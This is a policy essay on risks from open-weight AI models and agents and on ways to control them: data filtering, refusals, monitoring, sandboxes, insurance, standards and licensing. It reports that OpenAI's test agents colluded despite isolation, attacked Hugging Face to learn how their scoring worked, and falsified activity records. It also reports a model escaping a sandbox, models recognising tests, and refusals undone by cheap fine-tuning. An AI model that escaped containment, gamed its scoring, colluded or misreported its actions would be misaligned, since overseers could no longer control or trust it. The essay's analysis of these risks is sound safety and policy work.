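### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove documents about a dangerous subject before training begins, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents, and the filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

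The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models still did poorly on it after 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Safeguards that developers add after the main training have usually failed within a few hundred steps. But the 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and O'Brien and colleagues think collecting suitable text would be the bigger obstacle for an attacker.

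*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a much less reassuring result for filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A filtered model with about one billion weights needed training on only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. When they also trained the model to do badly on medical text throughout its original training, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many but still only about 0.01% of the text in the original training.

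The two experiments measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues asked the models questions about the subject, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the next word of a medical text. A model can get better at prediction by learning the style and vocabulary of medical writing, which should take much less training than learning the facts themselves.

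Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a research review (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), found the most durable results when developers filtered out a whole field of science. Filtering did less against general tendencies such as toxic language. It was unclear whether filtering could limit hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills.

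Agents raise a further problem because they can look things up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage. They point out that a person who could find the passage could read it without the model, but an agent could still save that person a lot of work.

### What Moonshot's cuts achieved

Moonshot filtered cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro and compared the model with a version trained on the unfiltered data. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks and the unfiltered version solved 90.5%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

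The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. One possible reason they didn't remove more is that they came late. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot built the new model on Kimi K3 and removed the material only from later stages of training. The original training, in which a model learns most of what it knows, stayed the same. Another possible reason is that a model that gets better at programming also gets better at hacking, whatever its developer removes.

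These are Moonshot's own numbers, and they describe the model as released, before anyone has trained it further. Still, few developers have published such a comparison, and it is useful evidence even though the effect was small.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would surpass any existing model, open or closed, at hacking, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Moonshot judged that K3.1 Pro met this standard because it trailed the best closed models and even a rival open model from DeepSeek, which scored 85.7%. Because the standard is relative, it lets open models become more dangerous every few months as long as closed models keep improving.

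### Trained refusals

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This changes what the model does with its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place, so a little further training can bring the harmful behaviour back. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on ten examples, costing less than $0.20, undid the refusals of a hosted OpenAI model. The same attack worked on an open model.

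Those models are now old, but refusals in recent open models have also been weak, leaving attackers little to remove. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its 2026 tests of open models' hacking skills. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that a company may also accidentally weaken an open model's refusals, without noticing, by training it further on the company's own harmless documents. This resembles carelessness more than misuse, and the company could catch the change by retesting the model.

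The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. The same was probably true of citizens band users, most of whom never bought an illegal amplifier. But each amplifier cost money, whereas one skilled team can remove a model's refusals and publish the altered model for everyone. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open models altered in this way already exist.

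The three-factor formula is misleading here for the same reason as with smoke alarms. Suppose refusals prevent 95% of the harm when in place, and 99% of users leave them in place. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.99, or 94% of harm avoided. But if the other 1% of users would have caused 60% of the serious harm, the refusals prevent only 0.95 × 0.40, or 38%.

### Monitoring by the provider

A company that hosts a model can screen requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns, check who its customers are and close accounts. It can also correct mistakes quickly because it can change the model for everyone at once, whereas a car recall works only if owners bring their cars in. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users and encourage self-harm, and the company restored the earlier version after outsiders pointed this out.

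None of this is possible with a copy that somebody has downloaded. OpenAI has also published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues say had more than three million downloads a month. If it turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could publish a safer version but could not make anyone switch to it.

People can still misuse hosted models. Some providers let customers train a model further, which can weaken its refusals, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that users can trick even heavily protected closed models into giving harmful answers. But each attempt leaves a record linked to an account, and a provider that notices the misuse can act.

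Developers of open models can keep some of this control for a while by releasing a model in stages. The Chinese company Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, then offered it as a hosted service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Tse and colleagues present this as a good example, though some of them work for Z.ai. A staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but the provider loses this control when it publishes the weights.

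### Permissions and isolation

The software around a model determines what the agent can access and do. An operator can let an agent read one folder but not the rest of the disk, or draft a payment but not send it. A sandbox is a stronger measure, a closed environment that cuts the agent off from other computers. It is a passive safeguard once somebody has set it up properly. Asking a person to approve each risky action is an active safeguard, and people who see dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

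Permissions protect operators from their own agents' mistakes and, when the operator is careful, protect other people from the agent too. They don't stop an operator who wants to cause harm, because that person decides what the agent may do. Filters that run outside the model have the same weakness. Casper and colleagues call them trivial to disable for anyone who runs the model themselves.

Even careful operators can misconfigure a sandbox. In August 2026, a set-up mistake let the AI model Kimi K3 escape one and reach the internet during security tests in the UK, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026). The incident caused no direct harm.

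### Agents that work against their limits

AI safeguards differ from fuses and seat belts in two ways. First, the user may be an adversary. Someone who tapes down a heater's safety switch doesn't want a fire, but someone who removes a model's refusals may want the harm those refusals prevent. Second, the agent itself, unlike an overloaded wire, may look for a way around its limits.

This second problem became serious in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn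 how the test's scoring worked, and their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Isolation and monitoring therefore both failed at a company with expert staff and full control of the models. The agents also falsified small parts of about 7% of the activity records that the investigators evaluated, so such records can be unreliable.

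The break-in is hard to classify as an accident, carelessness or misuse. OpenAI was arguably careless, but nobody there intended an attack, and the agents pursued it for days. The break-in is also weak evidence of how often customers' agents would do something similar, because these agents were working on hacking tasks. Some of the tasks had mistakenly been made impossible, which gave the agents a reason to look for another way to pass.

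Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), Boddy and Joseph propose measuring signals inside the model that indicate how persistently and independently it pursues a goal, and turning them down when they get too high. They had not tested the idea. With an open model, the operator could presumably switch such a control off.

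Agents are also harder to test than cars. A steering column behaves the same way in a laboratory as on the road, but Tse and colleagues note that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A good test result may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent will behave once deployed.

### Protecting the systems that agents attack

Safeguards can also go into the software that an agent might attack. Once a program's owner has repaired a flaw, nobody can exploit it, whether they have a hosted agent, an altered open model or no AI at all. Repairs also work against an agent that is acting on its own. They are similar to a ground-fault interrupter, which cuts the power regardless of what caused the current to leak.

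AI can help defenders find and repair flaws. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

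Formal verification can rule out a whole class of flaws. Programmers state a property precisely, such as that a program never writes outside its own part of the memory, and then construct a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The proof can cover every possible input, including those that nobody thought to test. For large programs this has traditionally taken experts years, but AI that writes proofs could greatly reduce that work. A proof covers only the stated property, so proving that a program writes only to its own memory would not stop an agent from logging in with a stolen password.

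AI can also help people find flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. If it helps people find 100 flaws a month in a program whose maintainers can check and repair only 60, 480 known flaws will remain unfixed after a year. Anyone with a similar model may be able to find them too.

A security fix can even help attackers before it protects users. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users, and that code can reveal the flaw while users are still exposed to it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in stages, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

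Installation is therefore the weak point, as it was with interrupters in older homes. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital may have to test an update before installing it on medical equipment, and some old devices no longer get updates. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Four to seven months may be enough time to update browsers but too short to update hospital equipment.

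### How much built-in safeguards can do

Haddon's case for passive protection applies fairly well to AI agents. Nobody can supervise everyone who runs an agent, and an agent may do damage before anyone notices. Few companies can train a leading model, so a regulator could easily find them, as with carmakers. *Beyond the Binary* calls the developers of open models the first line of defence and urges them to build safeguards into the models. Tse and colleagues add that users cannot reactivate an ability that a model never learned.

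There are also signs that this kind of protection could improve. Compared with filtering alone, Glarou and Jaggi's method tripled the amount of retraining an attacker needed in their smallest model and multiplied it by 20 in their largest. But Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 2,700 times larger than their largest model, which is a long way to extrapolate.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* replies that restricting open weights doesn't address the underlying weakness, because hosted models have it too when customers can train them further. That is true, but a hosted model's provider can inspect the training data customers upload and shut down the service if necessary, and nobody can do either with a downloaded copy. The paper is more persuasive when it argues that the existence of technical safeguards doesn't give developers a reason to use them, so the law has to. Moonshot made its cuts voluntarily, but a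 competitor that skips them saves work and may end up with a more capable model.

Built-in safeguards can probably provide most of the protection against accidents and casual misuse, especially in hosted models. They mainly delay a skilled attacker who has open weights, and for hacking, Moonshot's result suggests that the delay is short so far. The extra months are useful only if the owners of vulnerable systems repair them before open models gain the same abilities, and for many of those owners, some of the harm from a break-in would fall on other people.

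## AI agents: insurance and product standards

A company that gives its AI agent too many permissions saves time and effort, while its customers and strangers bear part of the risk. Insurers might change this by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them, as New York's fire insurers did over bad wiring. Those insurers could threaten to cancel a policy the property owner needed, and their surveyors could see whether the wiring was sound. Insurers of AI agents would need similar power over the companies they cover, and a way to tell which companies are careful.

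### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance creates moral hazard, but it also gives the insurer a reason to prevent losses. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard. This can happen only where people took too little care to begin with, since an insurer can't improve on incentives that were already right. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in the question, though it did not fund the research.

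Companies take too little care partly because they can't lose more than they own. Suppose a company with $100 million in assets runs agents that have a 1% chance each year of doing $2 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $20 million a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $100 million. A safeguard costing $4 million a year would halve the chance of an accident. It would prevent $10 million of expected damage a year but save the company only $500,000, so the company does without it.

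Now suppose the law makes the company insure the full $2 billion. If the premium equaled the expected damage, it would be $20 million a year, or $10 million with the safeguard, and the company would pay for the safeguard. But if the insurer can't check whether the safeguard is there, it has to charge the same premium either way. The company then saves nothing by having the safeguard, so it has even less incentive to add it than it had without insurance.

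Trout gives other reasons why the leading AI developers take too little care. They are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and safety research that one company pays for also helps its competitors. A company has some reason to make its product safe for its customers, who might otherwise leave, but people who aren't customers can't put the same pressure on it. Trout therefore expects insurance to be most useful against large accidents that hurt people who never bought the product.

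Insurers can make their customers more careful in several ways. They can make customers pay part of each loss, inspect their operations, charge less for safer practices or refuse to pay when a customer has broken the terms. They can also require specific safeguards. Cyber insurers, for example, require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases each plant's premium partly on the results.

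### Which customers insurers supervise

Insurers don't always make this effort. Supervising thousands of small customers costs far more than supervising one large customer with the same total cover, and people in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies paying out more than about $100 million. With a new risk, insurers usually sell small policies with many exclusions, then use the claims to work out what to charge. But if a single claim could ruin them, they either study the risk in advance or refuse to cover it.

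Research on pollution insurance fits this pattern. In the studies Trout cites, insurance did little good and sometimes did harm where pollution was minor and frequent, but it seems to have reduced catastrophes such as oil spills.

Specialised insurers and mutuals (insurers owned by their customers) tend to do more to prevent losses than other insurers. Competition can discourage prevention, because after one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price.

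By these criteria, insurers would do most to supervise the few companies that develop the most advanced models, and least to supervise the many people and small firms that use them. Trout therefore proposes that the law require only the leading developers to buy insurance, with cover of about $2 billion or more for specified catastrophes. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company, because they would then be insuring themselves. Trout thinks a law requiring every company that uses AI to buy insurance, with limits of around $100 million, would achieve little, because insurers would divide their efforts among too many companies and exclude catastrophes.

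The narrow version would be hard to put into practice. After talking to insurers, Trout expects them to charge about 6 to 10% of the maximum payout each year for cover of a few hundred million dollars, compared with at most 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. Those premiums would cover a full payout every 10 to 17 years, though nobody knows how likely such a loss is. Insurers would probably offer no cover much above $500 million, and the government would have to either push developers to form a mutual or force insurers to share the risk.

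### The case against relying on insurers

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). As Trout presents their argument, insurers often fail to control moral hazard or cooperate with one another, and charge too little to win customers. Abraham and Schwarcz don't count deductibles, the part of each loss that the customer pays, as a way for insurers to regulate behaviour, because they see a deductible as risk that remains uninsured. They accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses, which suggests that the disagreement is mainly about how common such insurers are.

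A liability insurer pays only when its customer is legally responsible for harm, so it can save money either by making accidents rarer or by making victims' cases harder to prove. Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff examine this problem in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), using the record of cyber insurance. According to Trout, they found that insurers hire lawyers who hide damaging information after a break-in. This may help the hacked company in court, but it also keeps other companies from learning how the attack worked.

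Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that insurers can judge how risky a particular AI company is. They expect premiums to depend on easily checked facts, such as the company's size and line of business, so better safeguards would do little to lower a company's premium. Trout replies that insurers can require a safeguard without knowing exactly how much it reduces the risk, and that premiums based on size at least discourage companies from using agents too widely. This reply is partly convincing, but insurers still have to know which safeguards work.

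Crime is harder still. An insured company can afford a larger ransom, so insurance may make it a more attractive target for attackers.

Some evidence from cyber insurance is more favourable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of German businesses in which insured firms' losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. But companies that buy insurance may already care more about security, and insurers reject some of the riskiest applicants, so the survey can't show that insurance made anyone safer.

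The paper also points out that the best quarter of cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market average. Ranking insurers by their results will always produce some gap, and luck or higher prices could explain part of it.

### An insurance system for agents

Trout and colleagues nevertheless think insurers could offer companies billions of dollars of cover for agents by 2030 if they cooperate. Trout and three co-authors work for AIUC, which develops and maintains AIUC-1, an audit standard for agents. Others work for insurers and brokers that would gain from a larger market. The co-authors also include academics and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, and they don't all endorse every claim. Their plan has eight components.

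| Component | What insurers and their partners would do | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Incident data | Pool reports of failures and near misses | Shared malpractice claims in anaesthesia |
| Catastrophe models | Estimate losses from failures that hit many customers at once | Hurricane models |
| Standards | Set minimum requirements for getting cover | Underwriters Laboratories |
| Contracts | State clearly which AI losses a policy covers | Cyber insurance, as a warning |
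| Risk selection | Test the agent and question the company before covering it | Ratings of towns' fire services |
| Pricing | Base premiums on test results, safeguards and amount of use | Safety discounts for nuclear plants |
| Monitoring | Repeat the tests while the policy is in force | Cyber insurers' scans of customers' systems |
| Incident response and claims | Stop the failure, find its cause and revise the standards | Cyber insurers' emergency hotlines |

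The anaesthesia example is encouraging. Insurers and American anaesthetists began to pool malpractice claims after premiums rose in the 1970s, and used them to work out safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Monitoring equipment and drugs also improved over those years, so pooling claims doesn't explain the whole decline.

Underwriters Laboratories is the main precedent for product standards. Trout and colleagues credit it with a 1996 standard for arc-fault interrupters, which cut the power when they detect sparking in a circuit. The National Electrical Code required the interrupters from 1999, and house fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. This 27% fall is weak evidence that the standard prevented fires without a comparison with other house fires. Insurers no longer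 fund the laboratory, so its recent work is a poor guide to what insurers would do.

A switch stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a company can give its agent new tools, and the provider can change the underlying model overnight. Trout and colleagues regard the speed of these changes as the main weakness of the comparison. They want testers to re-examine agents about every three months, using a standard that changes almost as often.

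### Setting a premium without past claims

Insurers normally set premiums from years of past claims, which hardly exist for agents. Trout and colleagues would use test results instead. Their formula, slightly simplified, is:

**premium = cost per failure × failure rate × amount of use × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin)**

Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks a year, tests suggest one costly failure in every 100,000 tasks, and each failure costs $20,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. An insurer might add 50% because the agent works in finance, take off 20% for good safeguards, and add 25% for the risk of failures hitting many customers at once. The adjusted loss is $200,000 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 1.25 = $300,000, and a 20% profit margin brings the premium to $375,000.

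The result is only as accurate as the failure rate used to calculate it. If the agent fails twice as often in real use as in the tests, the insurer should expect claims to exceed the premium. Such an error is more likely with models that recognise when someone is testing them. But past claims would also become outdated quickly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task agents can complete doubles about every four months, or eightfold over a one-year policy.

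AIUC's own analysis of public data suggests that AI incidents roughly quadrupled from 2023 to 2025 while use rose about twentyfold, so incidents fell by about 80% relative to use. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. As with road deaths, bystanders have more reason to care about the total than the rate. The worst incidents also seem to be getting more serious. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 families were suing AI companies over deaths.

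### One failure, many claims

Insurance works best when losses are independent. Bad wiring in one building rarely set fire to many others, so a fire insurer could use most customers' premiums to pay for the few who had fires. Losses from AI agents are less independent because more than 80% of companies' deployments depend on three model providers, according to Trout and colleagues.

An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of making a $1 million claim in a given year, should expect ten claims a year, or $10 million. If the failures are independent, it will rarely face more than 20 claims in a year. But if 300 of the customers use the same AI model, and their 1% chance comes entirely from a flaw in that model that would affect them all at once, then about once a century the insurer will face at least $300 million in claims. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer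 needs a large reserve for the bad year, and the cost of keeping that reserve raises everyone's premium.

Many companies can reduce the danger by switching to another provider's model if theirs fails, and providers often repair flaws quickly. For now, insurers mostly respond by capping payouts and excluding failures of the underlying model. This leaves customers exposed to the failures they can do least about. The exclusion is also hard to apply, because without detailed records nobody may be able to tell whether the model or the customer's own software caused the loss.

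### Exclusions and new policies

Insurers often cover AI agents unintentionally. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from older kinds of policy that neither mentioned AI nor excluded it. Insurers have started to add exclusions. Since January 2026, they have been able to exclude generative AI from general business liability policies using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy language for American insurers. The wording defines generative AI as a system that can create content or responses, including code, so it applies to agents as well as chatbots. Several large insurers have written their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80% of such exclusion forms.

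A few insurers sell separate cover for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. In *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, Rosanes (2026) reported in November that Cowbell had introduced an agent policy for small and medium-sized firms, meant to cover losses that standard policies leave out. Trout would expect an insurer to supervise such firms only lightly. The policy could still make them safer if cover depends on a few safeguards that Cowbell can check cheaply.

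Excluding AI from standard policies may make those policies less useful for improving safety. New York's fire insurers could threaten to withdraw all cover from a building because of one dangerous practice. A company with an AI exclusion loses only its cover for AI, so it can keep using an unsafe agent at its own risk. Insurers would have more influence if they continued to cover AI in the main policy on condition that customers followed certain rules, but they may be reluctant to do that until they know which rules work.

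### Standards and audits

Insurers could take those rules from an audit standard, much as a wiring inspector relied on a list of approved fittings. Trout and colleagues compare how four sets of AI rules deal with hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as showing users the source of a claim, and an agent must pass outside tests to be certified. NIST's voluntary risk management framework recommends such safeguards. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, has a general rule on checking outputs. Under the international standard ISO 42001, which doesn't mention hallucinations, organisations must define their own checks.

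In the paper's comparison, AIUC-1 is the most demanding standard. The paper discloses that its lead author's employer wrote AIUC-1, and it compares what the standards require, not whether certified agents cause less harm. AIUC-1 has no rules for the companies that supply the underlying model, where a flaw could affect the most customers. A more general standard like ISO 42001 needs revising less often and suits more kinds of system, but gives an insurer less to check.

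Audit quality is another problem. By some estimates the UK alone has more than 500 firms offering checks on AI systems, but few if any hold certificates from the national accreditation service. Firms that depend on repeat business from the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient, whereas insurers can lose money by relying on a bad audit and so have a reason to find out which auditors are good.

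The US government is also encouraging common standards. On 17 February 2026, NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. It asked for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a paper about agents' identity and authorisation by 2 April. It planned to hold sessions from April on barriers to AI adoption in particular industries, followed by further research and guidelines.

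The work on identity could be especially useful to insurers. If an agent damages another company's systems, the victim can't make a claim without knowing whose agent it was. Trout and colleagues note that Google's protocol for communication between agents was meant for use within one organisation and doesn't solve this problem on the open internet.

### Who would escape

Someone who runs an open-weight agent at home usually has no business insurance policy to lose and no corporate client demanding an audit. Trout and colleagues hope that model and cloud providers will eventually send insurers data on how customers use their agents, such as which tools the agents call. An agent running on a home computer doesn't have to send anyone this data. Its owner, like a driver with no savings, may also have little reason to buy insurance. Trout concedes that "insurers will never replace the police",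 and insurance also can't deal with people who intend harm.

Insurers could still protect some of these people's victims. A hospital's cyber insurer has to pay for the damage whatever tools the attacker used, so it has a reason to insist that the hospital install updates and keep backups. Such requirements could be insurers' most useful response to open-weight agents, because insurers can impose them without finding the person running the agent.

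Overconfident companies tend to buy less insurance than they should, and careful ones may go without it if insurers charge them as much as careless ones. Compulsory insurance would help, but the requirement would be hard to enforce. States can check for motor insurance when an owner registers a car, but there is no similar point at which to check every company that starts using an agent.

Some losses are also too large for insurers. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion, and almost none for worse ones, such as a terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease.

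American nuclear power shows one way to divide such a risk. Insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for anything beyond that. But the arrangement covers a small number of plants at known addresses, so it would be much easier to apply to the leading AI developers than to everyone who uses their models.

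### Who has to pay

Liability insurance can pass on only the costs that the law imposes. In the Air Canada case, the airline had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had invented. It is less clear who is responsible when one company trains a model, another builds an agent with it, and a customer decides what the agent may do. Hidden instructions on a web page may also divert the agent, and the page can change before anyone investigates.

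The legal standard for liability affects what insurers will do. Under negligence law, a victim must show that the company took too little care, and courts often judge this by what others in the industry do. Trout points out that an insurer covering a whole industry might prefer low standards across the industry, since better practice at one company could make the others look negligent. Strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm however careful it was, removes this problem and gives companies less reason to hide evidence of carelessness. With open-weight models, though, users held strictly liable often couldn't pay, and developers would be liable for uses they can't control.

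On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in at Hugging Face by the company's agents was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Seven months before the break-in, Trout had described a similar case, in which a model escapes during testing and commits serious cybercrimes, as the kind of accident that insurance might help to prevent. A ruling could clarify for developers and insurers what precautions such tests require, but it would be less informative about who should pay when a customer's agent does the damage.

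The federal government has meanwhile moved towards leniency. Eastland (2026) reports in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that on 12 November officials from President Trump's AI task force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for at least 12 months. An unnamed official said that fear of regulatory action could discourage AI companies from reporting what had gone wrong. A month earlier, the task force had warned developers to report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences.

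Insurers need more incident reports, and Trout and colleagues recommend both anonymous voluntary reporting, as in aviation, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. But a developer that expects no penalty has less reason to prevent an incident. Agencies could reduce this risk by protecting only companies that report promptly, while still penalising those that conceal an incident or ignore a known fault. The advice concerns action by regulators, not private lawsuits, so a company might still not report an incident if it feared that victims could use the report in court.

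## AI agents: licences, registration and professional duties

Insurers can influence only companies that want insurance, whereas a licence requirement applies to everyone who carries out the licensed activity. For AI agents, a government could license or register the company that develops the model, the company that deploys the agent, the person who runs it, or the agent itself.

| Who or what is covered | What the rule would check | Where a government could enforce it | Who could avoid it |
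|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Safety tests and security before training or release | Large data centres and domestic sales | Developers abroad, and anyone using weights that are already public |
| Firm that deploys the agent | Competence, finances and treatment of customers | The regulated business, such as moving money | Firms abroad, and services just outside the legal definition |
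| Person who runs the agent | Identity, or knowledge of how to run one safely | Accounts with model and cloud providers | People who run open models at home or borrow an account |
| The agent | Who answers for it and what it may do | Banks, websites and other services it contacts | Agents that pass for a person or break in |

### Developers

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of ability. Congress has not created such an agency. The main laws on advanced models impose duties on developers but don't require them to get permission first.

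The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, which is a form of registration rather than a licence. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

California's law on frontier developers, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 that requires developers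 to report incidents within 72 hours.

A licence would let a regulator stop a release instead of penalising the developer afterwards. This matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. But the regulator would have to decide which test results should block a release. Boddy and Joseph propose a compulsory test of an agent's persistence and independence, with a legal limit for all agents and lower limits in sensitive industries, but their measure is untested.

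Licensing could also protect established companies from competition. If the required tests and legal work cost $5 million, a company like OpenAI could easily pay, but most university laboratories could not. Requiring licences only for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would spare small developers, but it would also exempt anyone who found a way to build an equally dangerous model with less.

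Foreign developers are a bigger difficulty. An American licensing requirement would not have stopped Moonshot, in Beijing, from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. The United States could forbid American cloud companies to offer unlicensed models, which would deter most businesses from using them, but people could still share copies of the weights.

### Firms that offer financial agents

Britain has taken a different approach in finance. *Our approach to Agentic AI* (Financial Conduct Authority [FCA], 2026), published on 24 November, sets out what the regulator expects of companies whose agents handle people's money. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that a company may need FCA authorisation once its agent goes beyond giving information and starts to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments.

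The warning came as Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain. Meta says Muse can renew car insurance, chase refunds and make purchases. The FCA named no companies, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Financial Services Trigger Regulation Warning From UK Watchdog* (2026).

Britain licenses financial companies by activity. Parliament decides which kinds of financial business need authorisation, and a company doing that business needs it whether clerks, ordinary software or AI agents do the work. The law firm Freshfields' *Navigating the New Regulatory Momentum* (2025) describes British financial regulators as neither prescribing nor prohibiting particular technologies. Licensing the technology would instead require a licence from everyone who builds an agent, even one that sorts holiday photographs. Parliament would also have to define "agent" in words that stayed accurate as the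 software changed.

Licensing by activity makes it harder to escape regulation by relabelling a product. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. A bank and its senior managers remain responsible for following the rules when the bank uses another company's agent.

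The boundary is still hard to police. A company might launch an agent that tracks spending and later let it switch savings accounts, and somebody has to notice when the product becomes a regulated service. General-purpose assistants make this harder, because the same program may answer questions about cooking and pensions. According to the law firm Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned, found the activity-based system broadly sound but under pressure mainly from general-purpose AI. The FCA's published position is that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated financial advice, but *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026) questions this.

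Authorisation also leaves open who pays for an agent's mistakes. Suppose a customer lets an agent spend £100 a month and it buys something useless. The customer approved the budget but not that purchase. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers it unclear whether the customer, the AI developer, the payment company or the shop would be liable.

The greatest weakness of licensing by activity is that it covers only activities that already require a licence. Someone who uses an agent to manage their own savings generally needs no authorisation, because they are not running a financial business. Licensing also doesn't cover an agent that breaks into hospital computers, because that is a crime and not a licensed activity. Criminal law applies, but the police can enforce it only if they can find the person responsible.

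### People who run agents

Muse was downloaded more than 10 million times within three months of its American launch in September 2026. There were about as many citizens band licences in the late 1970s, and the FCC could not supervise their holders.

Studying for an examination could teach people to limit an agent's permissions and keep passwords away from it, but the record of driver education gives little reason to expect a large benefit. People who intend harm could also pass, and if the examination were online, an agent might take it for them.

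Checking who users are would be more practical. Companies that host models already have account and payment details for many customers, and a government could require them to verify these and keep records. This would help investigators after an incident and make it harder for someone to return under a new name. But it would exclude people who lack identity documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

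Strict checks could increase the danger. If they made hosted agents a nuisance to use, some people would switch to open models that no provider monitors, much as householders may do their own wiring where electricians are scarce. The checks would then be useful only if they prevented more harm among hosted users than was caused by those who left, and nobody has measured either amount.

### A number plate for agents

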